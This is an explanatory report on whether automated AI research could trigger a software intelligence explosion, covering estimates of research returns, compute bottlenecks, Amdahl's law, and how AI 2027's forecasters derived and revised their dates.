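The simplest model of the loop has no milestones and tracks only whether each improvement arrives sooner than the last. Forethought explains this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

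Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes 4.5. The first three doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. If this pattern continued without limit, infinitely many doublings would happen within eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, as Thorstad argues, but an explosion requires only that each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before.

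A single number, r, expresses this condition. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one. If the amount of AI labour is proportional to efficiency, there are also twice as many researchers to do it. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

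times as long as the last. Above r = 1, progress accelerates. Below it, progress slows, and at exactly 1 efficiency grows exponentially at a steady rate.

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes two months. At r = 1.2, each later doubling takes 89% as long as the one before, so the first five, which raise efficiency 32-fold, take about 8 months, and the next five take another four and a half. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before, so the first five take about 15 months and the next five take nearly three years.

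The two paths diverge slowly at first. The second doubling would take 1.8 months on one path and 2.4 on the other, and measures of software progress are not nearly accurate enough to tell these apart. By the time the difference was obvious, AI research might already be several times faster than at the start.

Takeoff can be fast even if r is below 1. With r = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, efficiency would rise about 30-fold in a little under a year. Forethought very roughly compares this with the yearly improvement in the best AI systems in early 2025 from software, hardware and higher spending combined, but the rise would start from AI that could already do the work of AI researchers. The initial jump in research labour can produce a year of very fast progress by itself, and r determines whether progress is even faster the following year.

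### What is r?

Nobody can measure r for AI researchers before they exist. But r also describes human research, so economists can estimate it by comparing the number of times software efficiency has doubled in a field with the growth in research effort. Epoch AI has done this for several fields, and Forethought collected its central estimates. The last column applies the formula above to a first doubling of two months.

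| Field | Central estimate of r | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 15 months |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimization) | 1.1 | 9 months |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 7 months |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 | 6 months |
| Boolean satisfiability (solving logic puzzles) | 3.5 | 5 months |

Image recognition is probably the most relevant of these to current AI, but its 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4, which includes both a slowdown and a rapid explosion. The estimate is also for training efficiency, while the simple version of the loop depends on how cheaply a company can run models. Epoch AI's own account of the research, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, notes that frequent measurements of software research are rare and warns that the simple model can overstate the case for an explosion.

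*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for Epoch AI, added an estimate for language models. They first measured research effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates were above 1 for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, and highest for language models, but the ranges were wide and overlapped considerably.

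They then measured research effort more directly, using data from OpenAI after 2022. The company's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models in general grew about threefold. If computing power accounts for two thirds of research input, roughly its share of research spending, these figures imply an r of about 0.96. So for language models, the kind of AI that matters most here, two reasonable ways of measuring research effort put r on opposite sides of the threshold.

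Both measures miss research that spills over from elsewhere. Language models use residual connections, which owe much to work on image recognition, but a count of papers about language omits that work. Similarly, a count of OpenAI's staff leaves out the university research that OpenAI builds on. Ho and Whitfill think r may be higher than these estimates suggest, because universities have probably expanded their research more slowly than companies have. They also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume that progress was steady.

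The model may also be wrong. Economists developed it for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, and it may not hold for a thousandfold increase. It sets no limit on how much research people can do in parallel, so with enough researchers it predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes. It also represents an explosion as more researchers, whereas most people who imagine one are thinking of smarter researchers. An unlimited number of copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would probably discover very little. Finally, the economic model assumes that adding labour is enough, even without more chips for experiments. Ho and Whitfill's simplest correction for this cuts all their estimates of r by two thirds, to below 1.

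Kokotajlo and Lifland, by contrast, implicitly use an r of about 4. They worked backwards from their guess that increasing the research stock from 10 to 15 would make research labour five times as valuable. That is about 0.6 doublings of the stock and 2.3 doublings of the value of labour, a ratio of about 4. Their more cautious guess was that the same gain would take an increase from 10 to 20, which would make r 2.3. In 2022, Davidson's best guess for r was 2, and by early 2025 he had lowered it to 1.2.

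The disagreement is mainly about what counts as a doubling. Researchers usually measure software progress by how much less computation a new algorithm needs to match an old result. Kokotajlo and Lifland would also measure how much more computation the old algorithm would need to match the new result, and sometimes no amount would be enough. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who could study chess for billions of years without becoming as good as the best chess programs. Davidson doubles his estimate of r to allow for new abilities of this kind, and they think he should raise it further.

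They have a point, since most of the value of recent AI comes from new abilities rather than from old ones at a lower price. But an allowance for new abilities is hard to test, and it is large enough to raise r from below 1 to well above 1. Ho and Whitfill suggest experiments that could help, such as randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing how much they discover, or measuring the gains from better algorithms and better data separately. These results would be more useful than another estimate from the same historical record.

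### How fast and how far

Forecasting the whole explosion requires a starting speed, a value of r, and an estimate of how much software can improve before it nears its limit. The limit matters because r has to fall as researchers approach it. Davidson has built several models like this. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland's summary, his 2023 model gave a 65% chance that software progress would accelerate on its own once AI research was fully automated. If it did, effective compute would typically grow by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

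By early 2025 he estimated a 50% chance that full automation would compress three years of ordinary AI progress into one. He equates three years of progress with a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, or 10 to 13 doublings. If r is 1.2, his central value, and the first doubling takes two months, ten doublings take about twelve and a half months, which roughly fits his 50% estimate. A first doubling of one month would halve that time. With a two-month first doubling but an r of 0.8, ten doublings would take about four years.

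This forecast is much milder than AI 2027's. Davidson's three years of progress in one would be alarming, particularly if it began with AI that already matched the best researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland's central estimate is more than a century of software research, at human pace, in about the same time. Someone could accept Davidson's model and still think that progress in the scenario's autumn of 2027 is far too fast.

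How far the process could go depends on the physical limits to efficiency. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate that better software could increase effective compute by about 13 factors of ten. They assume the human brain performs about 10^24 arithmetic operations while learning over a lifetime, and they expected training GPT-6, which didn't yet exist, to take about 10^29. If each operation is equally useful, the brain learns with 100,000 times less computation than GPT-6, which gives the first five factors of ten.

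But people are far from perfect learners. They spend only a small part of their lives in focused study, their brains have to fit inside a skull and run on food, and they can share what they know only through language. Davidson estimated that better data and better algorithms could add another 4 to 12 factors of ten. That makes the total 9 to 17, and 13 is the midpoint.

Thirteen factors of ten is about 43 doublings. If the first doubling took two months, all 43 would take about 18 months with r fixed at 1.2, but more than 1,500 years with r fixed at 0.8. In practice r would change, but this is why a difference of a few tenths matters so much for the later stages of an explosion.

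The estimate of 13 is very rough, and Davidson and colleagues say they have limited confidence in the conclusions of the research note it appears in. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson said he had asked various people how much more efficient than the brain AI could become, then had others review the results. He called the estimates of the limits especially speculative and agreed that his simulations should have used a much wider range, with more weight on very dramatic explosions.

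GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI, uses a far lower limit. By default, it assumes that software can never become more than 10,000 times as efficient as it was in early 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this is much too low. It still allows 13 doublings, which by Davidson's estimate is at least three years of ordinary progress, although human researchers would use up some of them before AI took over the research. A limit as low as GATE's would rule out most of what happens in AI 2027 after the summer of 2027, but would still allow a short and very fast burst of progress at the start.

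## Could scarce computing power or unautomated work stop the loop?

The simplest version of the software loop assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the amount of research. That could fail inside the AI company, long before anyone has to build a factory. The researchers might not have enough chips for their experiments, or some part of the work might stay slow because AI can't do it.

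### More researchers, same chips

People who expect a chip shortage to stop the loop can accept that a million AI researchers would waste less computing power than human researchers do. They can still argue that once the AIs were using every chip well, adding another million would help little, and progress would start to slow because ideas get harder to find.

Economists have a standard formula for this kind of shortage, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

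Y = (aL^p + (1 − a)K^p)^(1/p)

Here Y is the speed of software progress, L is research labour and K is the computing power available for experiments. The number a sets the weight of labour, and p describes how easily labour can replace computing power. Suppose a is 0.5 and L and K both equal 1 today, so Y is also 1. If p is negative and labour grows without limit while K stays fixed, L^p shrinks towards zero and Y approaches a ceiling of 0.5^(1/p). At p = −1 the ceiling is 2, so even infinitely many AI researchers would only double the speed of progress. At p = −0.2 it is 32, and when p is zero or above there is no ceiling.

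| p | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | None |

The takeoff supplement to AI 2027 has progress multipliers of 25, 250 and 2,000. If more labour were the only change, a multiplier of 250 would require p to be above about −0.13, and 2,000 would require p above about −0.09. Most estimates from other industries are lower. Tom Davidson recounts in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that researchers at Epoch AI borrowed a figure from American manufacturing that corresponds to a p of about −0.4. He understood that estimates from the wider economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100.

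The ceiling also depends on a, the weight given to computing power. A reader's comment on the Alignment Forum's copy of Davidson's note, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a world with our chips but only one AI researcher, who thinks slowly. If people there used the same formula with equal weights, they would conclude that they had little to gain from billions of superintelligences. They would be wrong, because their world is extremely short of labour. Our own world might be short of either labour or computing power. At p = −0.2, the ceiling is 243 if computing power has a weight of one third, but only 7.6 if it has a weight of two thirds, roughly its share of research spending in Ho and Whitfill's work for Epoch AI.

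A popular thought experiment doesn't count against a low ceiling, though it may seem to. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, observe that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers. This doesn't imply that ten times as many would speed it up dramatically. At p = −1, cutting labour to a tenth reduces the speed to 18% of today's, while multiplying labour by ten less than doubles it, so a big slowdown from losing researchers is what we would expect if the ceiling were low.

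### What the companies' spending shows

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the only direct attempt to measure p for AI research. It uses 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. The paper estimates the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − p), which is the percentage by which companies increase their computing power per employee when computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to staff. Labour can replace computing power without limit if the elasticity is above 1, but only up to a ceiling if it is below 1.

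They got two opposite answers. When they treated computing power itself as the input, the elasticity was 2.58. Computing power had become much cheaper while wages rose, and companies bought so much more of it that the share of their spending that went to staff fell. This happens when one input easily replaces the other.

In the second version, the input was the number of near-frontier experiments a company's research chips could complete, where each experiment is a training run as large as those for its best models. The elasticity was then −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The conclusion reverses because frontier models grew faster than chips got cheaper, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a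 growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't easily do without them.

Neither answer is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was a third of training computing power at every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Their headcounts include sales and office staff, and they pieced together many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites.

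They also repeated the analysis on parts of the data and with different measures, and describe the results as qualitatively similar. That is fair for most of the checks, including one that used only DeepMind, where the wage data is best. But when they calculated the price of computing power differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. This is within about one standard error of the threshold of 1, so the true value could be on either side. If 0.89 is correct, it implies a ceiling of around 300.

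*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote with Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, calls the 2025 findings inconclusive and lists no newer estimate. It also lists a different estimate of how OpenAI used its research chips in 2024. The ratio of computing power for experiments to computing power for final training runs was nine to one, whereas Whitfill and Wu had assumed one to three. The definitions may differ, and a wrong ratio wouldn't affect the findings if the true ratio had stayed constant, but outsiders don't know whether it did.

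Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough calculation that doesn't need the elasticity. They estimated that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. Productivity gains reported for engineers suggest that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. On these numbers the loop can't yet sustain itself, although the 9% has been rising and both figures are very uncertain.

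### Getting more from each experiment

Davidson gives many reasons to expect weaker bottlenecks in AI research than in manufacturing. Estimates of p have the same two weaknesses as the model behind r. They are based on small changes, in this case roughly twofold shifts in the ratio of labour to capital, and they measure the effect of adding workers but not of making workers smarter or faster. Estimates over longer periods also tend to put p closer to zero, perhaps because companies need time to reorganize around whichever input has become plentiful. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganize a laboratory in days or weeks.

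His more important reply is that researchers need chips only to run experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments on near-frontier models count, and that their number stays the same because better algorithms improve the frontier models too. Davidson replies that the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the total supply of AI chips. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

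This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, but weaker evidence about an explosion with a fixed stock of chips, because scale itself seems to have produced some of the decade's progress. Chan and colleagues point out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small gains in little ones. Cunningham and colleagues' survey includes one estimate that training efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year for frontier models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Researchers limited to small experiments might therefore miss much of what matters at full scale.

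AI researchers could also choose their experiments better. In a LessWrong discussion of AI 2027, one commenter guessed that the best employees of an AI company use computing power ten times as well as the median employee, and that AI with much better research taste and flawless execution could make each experiment over 100 times more useful. In the formula, this has the same effect as adding chips, so making every experiment 100 times as informative would raise a ceiling of 32 to 3,200. Kokotajlo and Lifland's large multipliers depend on such gains, but nobody has seen research taste beyond the human range.

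Davidson concluded that p is most likely between −0.2 and 0, so computing power would probably not stop an explosion early on but might well do so later. He says that values in this range make little difference until labour has grown by several factors of ten, though in the table, progress with 1,000 times the labour is already three times slower at −0.2 than at 0. He tentatively gave a 10–40% chance that effective compute for training would grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. A smaller burst is easier to reconcile with a ceiling. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates a roughly 60% chance of more than three years of progress in under one year, but only about a 20% chance of more than ten.

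Companies could settle much of this by randomly giving research teams different amounts of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions, such as asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. But doublings reveal very little about the ceiling. With equal weights, twice the labour makes progress 1.33 times as fast at p = −1 and 1.41 times as fast at p = 0, and no manager can judge that difference. A better test would give all teams the same chips for experiments but give some teams hundreds of times more AI labour than others. If the extra labour kept helping, the ceiling would have to be high.

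### The part that stays slow

A different limit comes from Amdahl's law, a rule that engineers use to work out how much faster a computer will run if they speed up only part of its work. It is also why coding that is 100 times faster can leave a whole project less than twice as fast. If AI makes 90 hours of a 100-hour project ten times faster, they take 9, the other 10 stay as they were, and the project is 5.3 times as fast. Even if the 90 hours take no time at all, the other 10 remain, so it can never be more than 10 times as fast. In general, if a share f of the work doesn't speed up and the rest becomes s times faster,

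overall speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s),

which can't exceed 1/f.

At the speeds in AI 2027, AI would have to speed up almost all of the work. For a multiplier of 25, at most 80 hours of a 2,000-hour working year can be work that AI doesn't speed up. The limit is eight hours for a multiplier of 250 and one hour for a multiplier of 2,000.

A LessWrong blogger argued that AI 2027 is a bet against Amdahl's law. Besides designing and running experiments, people who work on AI clean data, write tests, build training environments and look after long training runs, and a field like health care may need its own data and experts. Some of these jobs will presumably be harder to automate. If even a few of them stay at human speed, the large speedups in AI 2027 become impossible.

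After a long discussion with readers, the blogger withdrew much of this objection in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*. It had assumed that a superhuman AI researcher is superhuman only at what people with that job title do. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that an AI reaches this milestone only when it is superhuman at every task that could hold research back, so an AI that still needs people for a tenth of the work hasn't reached it. An AI that does reach it works 30 times as fast as a person even on its worst tasks. If a tenth of the work were done only 30 times as fast and the rest took no time, research would still be 300 times as fast, as long as nobody had to wait for computers.

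The reply is correct, but it answers less of the objection than it seems to. A broader milestone is harder to reach, and people have to reach it without help from the AI it describes. Greenblatt thought that such a system would probably have to match or beat the best human experts at basically everything except vision. Amdahl's law then becomes a reason to expect a fast takeoff to begin later, rather than a reason to doubt it. The blogger accepted this but still found it hard to believe in multipliers in the hundreds when supplies of chips, data and human experts are nearly fixed.

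With 90% of the work automated, the whole process can speed up by at most 10 times. At 99% the limit is 100 times, and at 99.9% it is 1,000. Going from 90% to 99% therefore raises the limit tenfold, as much as automating the first 90% did. A company might see fairly modest gains for years and then very large ones as AI takes over the last few tasks.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into a model. Each 1% improvement in AI technology reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do by a fixed percentage, μ. Suppose that share is now 10%. If μ is 1, it takes 3.3 doublings of the technology to bring the share down to 1%. If μ is 0.25, it takes more than 13, about as many as Davidson expects from a three-year burst of progress. The remaining human work could therefore hold back most of that burst, even though AI would eventually take over that work.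 The model leaves out shortages of computing power by design, so it can't show that the whole loop would run.

AI could also speed up only some kinds of improvement, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to cause growth spurts. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates the cost of that process, the total falls only by half, and then progress stalls until AI can help with the other. The researchers expect AI to help most where people can easily check a result, such as in making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new architectures.

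Current AI systems do seem to be this uneven. In the company reports that Cunningham and colleagues reviewed, AI models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimization problem, but rarely solved complex debugging problems. Davidson and colleagues have shown in theory that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could produce an explosion despite such gaps. But Chan and colleagues say there is no empirical data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow research.

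We still need a full list of the tasks that go into a new model, with the hours people still spend on each. The blogger looked for one and found nothing that covered more than the experiments. If each generation of AI at least halved the human hours needed for a comparable model, people would not be doing the last tenth of the work for long. But if the same few tasks kept taking the same number of hours, the multiplier would level off, as Amdahl's law predicts.

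### Data, training time and results that are hard to check

Companies have trained their models mainly on internet text and on examples written by people. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present pace of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are. In mathematics and coding, models now generate attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. AI research is partly suited to this, because an AI can change a training method, run it and see whether the result improves. Better algorithms may also get more out of the same data. If models keep getting better at AI research after 2028 while the supply of human text falls behind, data is not what limits the loop.

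Training runs also take time, and the largest can last three months or more. In September of the scenario, algorithmic progress runs at 50 times its normal pace, so a three-month run would finish with methods that were out of date by more than twelve years of ordinary research. OpenBrain would have to use shorter runs. A one-week run on the same chips does about a thirteenth as much arithmetic, and at the usual threefold yearly gain in efficiency, making up the difference takes about 2.3 years of ordinary research. That research would take 17 days at 50 times the normal pace, but more than five months at five times. Long runs would therefore delay the start of an explosion more than its later stages, although a company that uses its efficiency gains to shorten runs has less left over for better models.

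Companies can also keep improving a model after its main training run, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2. The more they can improve it this way, the less the time needed for full-length training runs limits the loop. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how far such improvement can go. Outsiders could learn a lot by comparing successive models and checking how much of each gain required a new full-length run.

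Tasks whose success is hard to check may be the most serious of these limits, because they affect both how AI learns research and what an explosion would produce. A computer can't easily check whether a research programme was worth starting, or whether a business plan or legal argument is good. Lifland doubts that this puts coding far ahead of other skills. In a comment quoted by the blogger, he argues that coding projects lasting months have vague goals and few intermediate results that can be checked automatically, so an AI that masters them must already have learned to handle unclear work. That would make a narrow explosion less likely, but it would also make the Automated Coder harder to build.

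The loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI becomes extraordinarily good at those and at other easily checked work, such as much of mathematics, while improving far more slowly at most of what the economy needs. Lifland answered that skill at long and varied projects should carry over to other fields, and that an AI that learns from very little data could quickly pick up whatever specialist knowledge it lacked. He conceded that the takeoff supplement doesn't justify this step thoroughly, because the group hadn't got around to it.

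Forecasters could test this by giving each new model two sets of tasks that take skilled people equally long, one that a computer can mark and one that only experts can judge. If scores on both sets rise at about the same rate, Lifland is probably right that the skills carry over. If the gap between the scores keeps widening, even an explosion in AI research could leave AI mediocre at much other work.

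## How did the authors arrive at 2027, and how have their dates moved?

The group chose 2027 before it had a timelines model. It had been writing a story set in 2027 for more than a year when AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* appeared alongside the scenario. *Timelines Forecast* used two methods to date the start of takeoff, partly to check the date the group already had. The model changed the view of at least one member, Lifland, who shortened his own forecast when early versions gave earlier dates than he had expected.

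Both methods forecast the superhuman coder, the milestone at which the takeoff supplement begins.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

The first method extends METR's time-horizon trend until AI can handle tasks long enough to cover everything a company's programmers do. It needs a starting horizon, a doubling time and a target horizon. The supplement started from about 15 minutes, the horizon at 80% success of the best public model in March 2025.

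Suppose, for illustration, that the horizon doubles every five months and that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours. Getting there from 15 minutes takes 13 doublings, or 65 months, so the superhuman coder would arrive in August 2030.

The supplement also gave a lot of weight to a superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve the same 13 doublings take 37 months, which moves the date to April 2028. The argument for such a curve is that long tasks may differ less from one another than short ones do. A programmer who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, whereas going from a minute's work to an hour's takes many new skills. And an AI that could do everything people can do would have no finite horizon.

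The shape of the curve affects the date more than the target does. Raising the target from one working year to ten would add 17 months on the steady trend but less than four months on the superexponential curve.

### Adding up the gaps

The second method, benchmarks-and-gaps, starts from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems on which METR compared AI with human experts. The forecasters first estimated when AI would reach the top of that benchmark. Such a system would still not be a superhuman coder, so they listed what it would lack and estimated how long each gap would take to close. The gaps included longer tasks, larger codebases, work without ready-made feedback, several projects at once, specialist skills, and cost and speed. They also allowed time for gaps they hadn't thought of. In the simulation, AI speeds up the research as the gaps close.

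A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* objected that such forecasts have a poor record, because people are bad at guessing which abilities a task needs and find new gaps once they have closed the first ones. One of the supplement's authors accepted the warning, but replied that with earlier benchmarks it was clearer in advance that solving them would fall far short of superhuman coding. People once thought, for example, that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well. The allowance for unknown gaps is the right response, but nobody can estimate its size from data.

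The forecasters then adjusted the result for things the model left out. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* gives the medians from the second method and the adjusted forecasts, with 80% ranges in brackets.

| Forecaster | Benchmarks-and-gaps model | All things considered |
|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Nikola Jurkovic, a co-author of the supplement | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |
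| FutureSearch | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The first method gave Lifland a median of 2027. FutureSearch added a year to its model's date, mainly because governments might intervene, a leading company might stumble, or companies might not make superhuman coders their top priority. The scenario's superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, earlier than all three adjusted medians and about three years earlier than Lifland's. All the forecasts still gave 2027 a substantial chance.

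### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a blogger called titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Its most damaging criticism was of the superexponential curve. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. With a first doubling of five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, in May 2029, and the AI passes any finite target before then.

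This means the model's date barely depends on measurements of today's AI. Suppose the best AI of March 2025 could have handled only one-second tasks rather than 15-minute ones, making it 900 times weaker. It would have needed nearly ten more doublings, which would add four years on a steady trend. On the superexponential curve they add about eight months, and the superhuman coder still arrives by the end of 2028.

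One could reply that nobody would assume the same curve if AI could manage only one second of work, because the 10% is a judgement about AI at its present level. But then the forecast depends mostly on that judgement, and the supplement's simulations and fitted trends made that easy to miss.

titotal also objected that the curve fits the past badly. Run backwards, it makes each earlier doubling about 11% longer than the one that followed. If a doubling takes five months now, the horizon would have been about one second in mid-2017. METR's original trend, with a doubling every seven months, puts that point in mid-2019. One can reply that the curve may have begun to steepen only recently, and METR's later estimates do show faster growth, but in early 2025 there was little data to support that.

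AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* rejects most of the criticisms and denies that the remaining mistakes make the model bad. But the group conceded that a graph it had posted on Twitter didn't closely match the typical path in its own model. It dropped one argument for the superexponential curve, which had relied on the gap between companies' internal and released models. It also accepted that its RE-Bench and time-horizon forecasts fitted together poorly, and that it might be better to leave RE-Bench out.

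According to a note the group added to the supplement, the corrections lengthened Lifland's timelines noticeably but not greatly. His median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025 because of both the corrections and new evidence that AI tools could slow down experienced programmers.

Readers disagreed about whether such a rough model is worth having. A commenter on *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* thought that some hedging against unknown unknowns was wise, but that a probabilistic model was still better than none. That seems right as long as the people who use the result can see which numbers came from data, but in this case many of them saw only the predicted year.

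### The AI Futures Model

The replacement, the AI Futures Model, came out at the end of December 2025. It covers both the timeline and the takeoff in three stages. AI first automates coding, then research taste, and then drives an intelligence explosion.

In the first stage, the model adds up the coding work done by people and by AI agents. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. More coding labour allows more experiments, which improve algorithms and so raise effective compute further. In the second stage, AI also gets better at choosing experiments. Two of the most important inputs are how fast AI's research taste improves and how much more a top researcher's taste is worth than a median researcher's. Lifland first estimated the second input at 3.7, then raised it to 4.

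The first milestone is now the Automated Coder, a somewhat lower bar than the superhuman coder it replaced. The first version of the model still set that milestone's date from time horizons. Its central dates were May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, as the Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026) reported in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. Much of the delay, which he put at about four years, came from the software loop, where the new model assumes smaller early speed-ups than the old one. He attributed the delay instead to shortages of electricity, data centres and chips, which he said the new model took into account.

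In November, after seeing early results from the model, Lifland had already moved his median date for AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything to 2035.

### Uplift and revenue as new starting points

By August 2026 the group had lost confidence in using time horizons to estimate the date. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed strongly about how superexponential the trend would be, a point titotal had made a year earlier.

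The group's preferred substitute is coding uplift, which is labour uplift for software engineers alone. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the simple version of the method tracks the uplift minus 1 and assumes that this quantity doubles at a steady rate:

uplift after t months = 1 + (u − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here u is the present uplift and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. With these estimates, the extra productivity has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

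The date the formula gives depends partly on present uplift, and estimates of that varied widely. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, the Automated Coder arrives in spring 2030 if present uplift is 1.04 and in autumn 2027 if it is 4.

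The doubling time also relies on Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would be a doubling about every two months. The group lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the second survey concerned an unusually strong model, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. People who overrate their productivity by the same amount every time wouldn't distort the doubling time much. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the update's 1.25 is the median from a survey of 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 is a geometric mean from a later survey.

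A reader commenting on the update raised a more basic objection. An uplift of 20 multiplies the output of people working with AI, so if there are no people, the output is zero. Evidence that programmers are faster therefore doesn't show that a company could do without them. The full model partly deals with this by requiring that AI eventually be able to do every coding task, but the simple formula doesn't.

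The third method uses revenue. So far, the leading AI company's annualized revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. AI Futures Project extended this relation and guessed how much a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters assumed this growth would soon slow and used five- to sevenfold a year as their median.

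All three methods gave similar dates. This surprised Kokotajlo and made him slightly more confident, since he had guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head. But the agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because the methods feed into the same model, the same few people chose the inputs, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift formula before he set his own uplift inputs. The group acknowledged that it might have unconsciously leaned towards its existing views.

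The authors then adjusted the model's dates using their own judgement. Kokotajlo moved his forecast only a month earlier, because extrapolating the scenario's schedule at about three quarters of its speed gave mid-2027. Lifland moved his later to allow for shortages of training data and unknown faults in the model. A similar adjustment had worked well for him in 2025, when the model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder and he chose 2030. Brendan Halstead, a newer member of the team, thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too high and cut it to 60%.

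| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The August update also made the forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, government intervention to slow it. The group's earlier documents had implied that its dates allowed for such delays, but the authors hadn't thought much about this, and some had assumed the opposite. In 2025, FutureSearch had added time for these delays. So the new condition may explain part of any difference between the older and newer dates.

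### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, the group moved its dates much earlier, mainly because METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast.

Under the takeoff supplement's formula, that requires a labour uplift of a little over four. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which gave earlier dates than the other two authors' inputs, the AI Futures Model had put the chance of a multiplier of 1.7 or more in November 2026 at under 4%.

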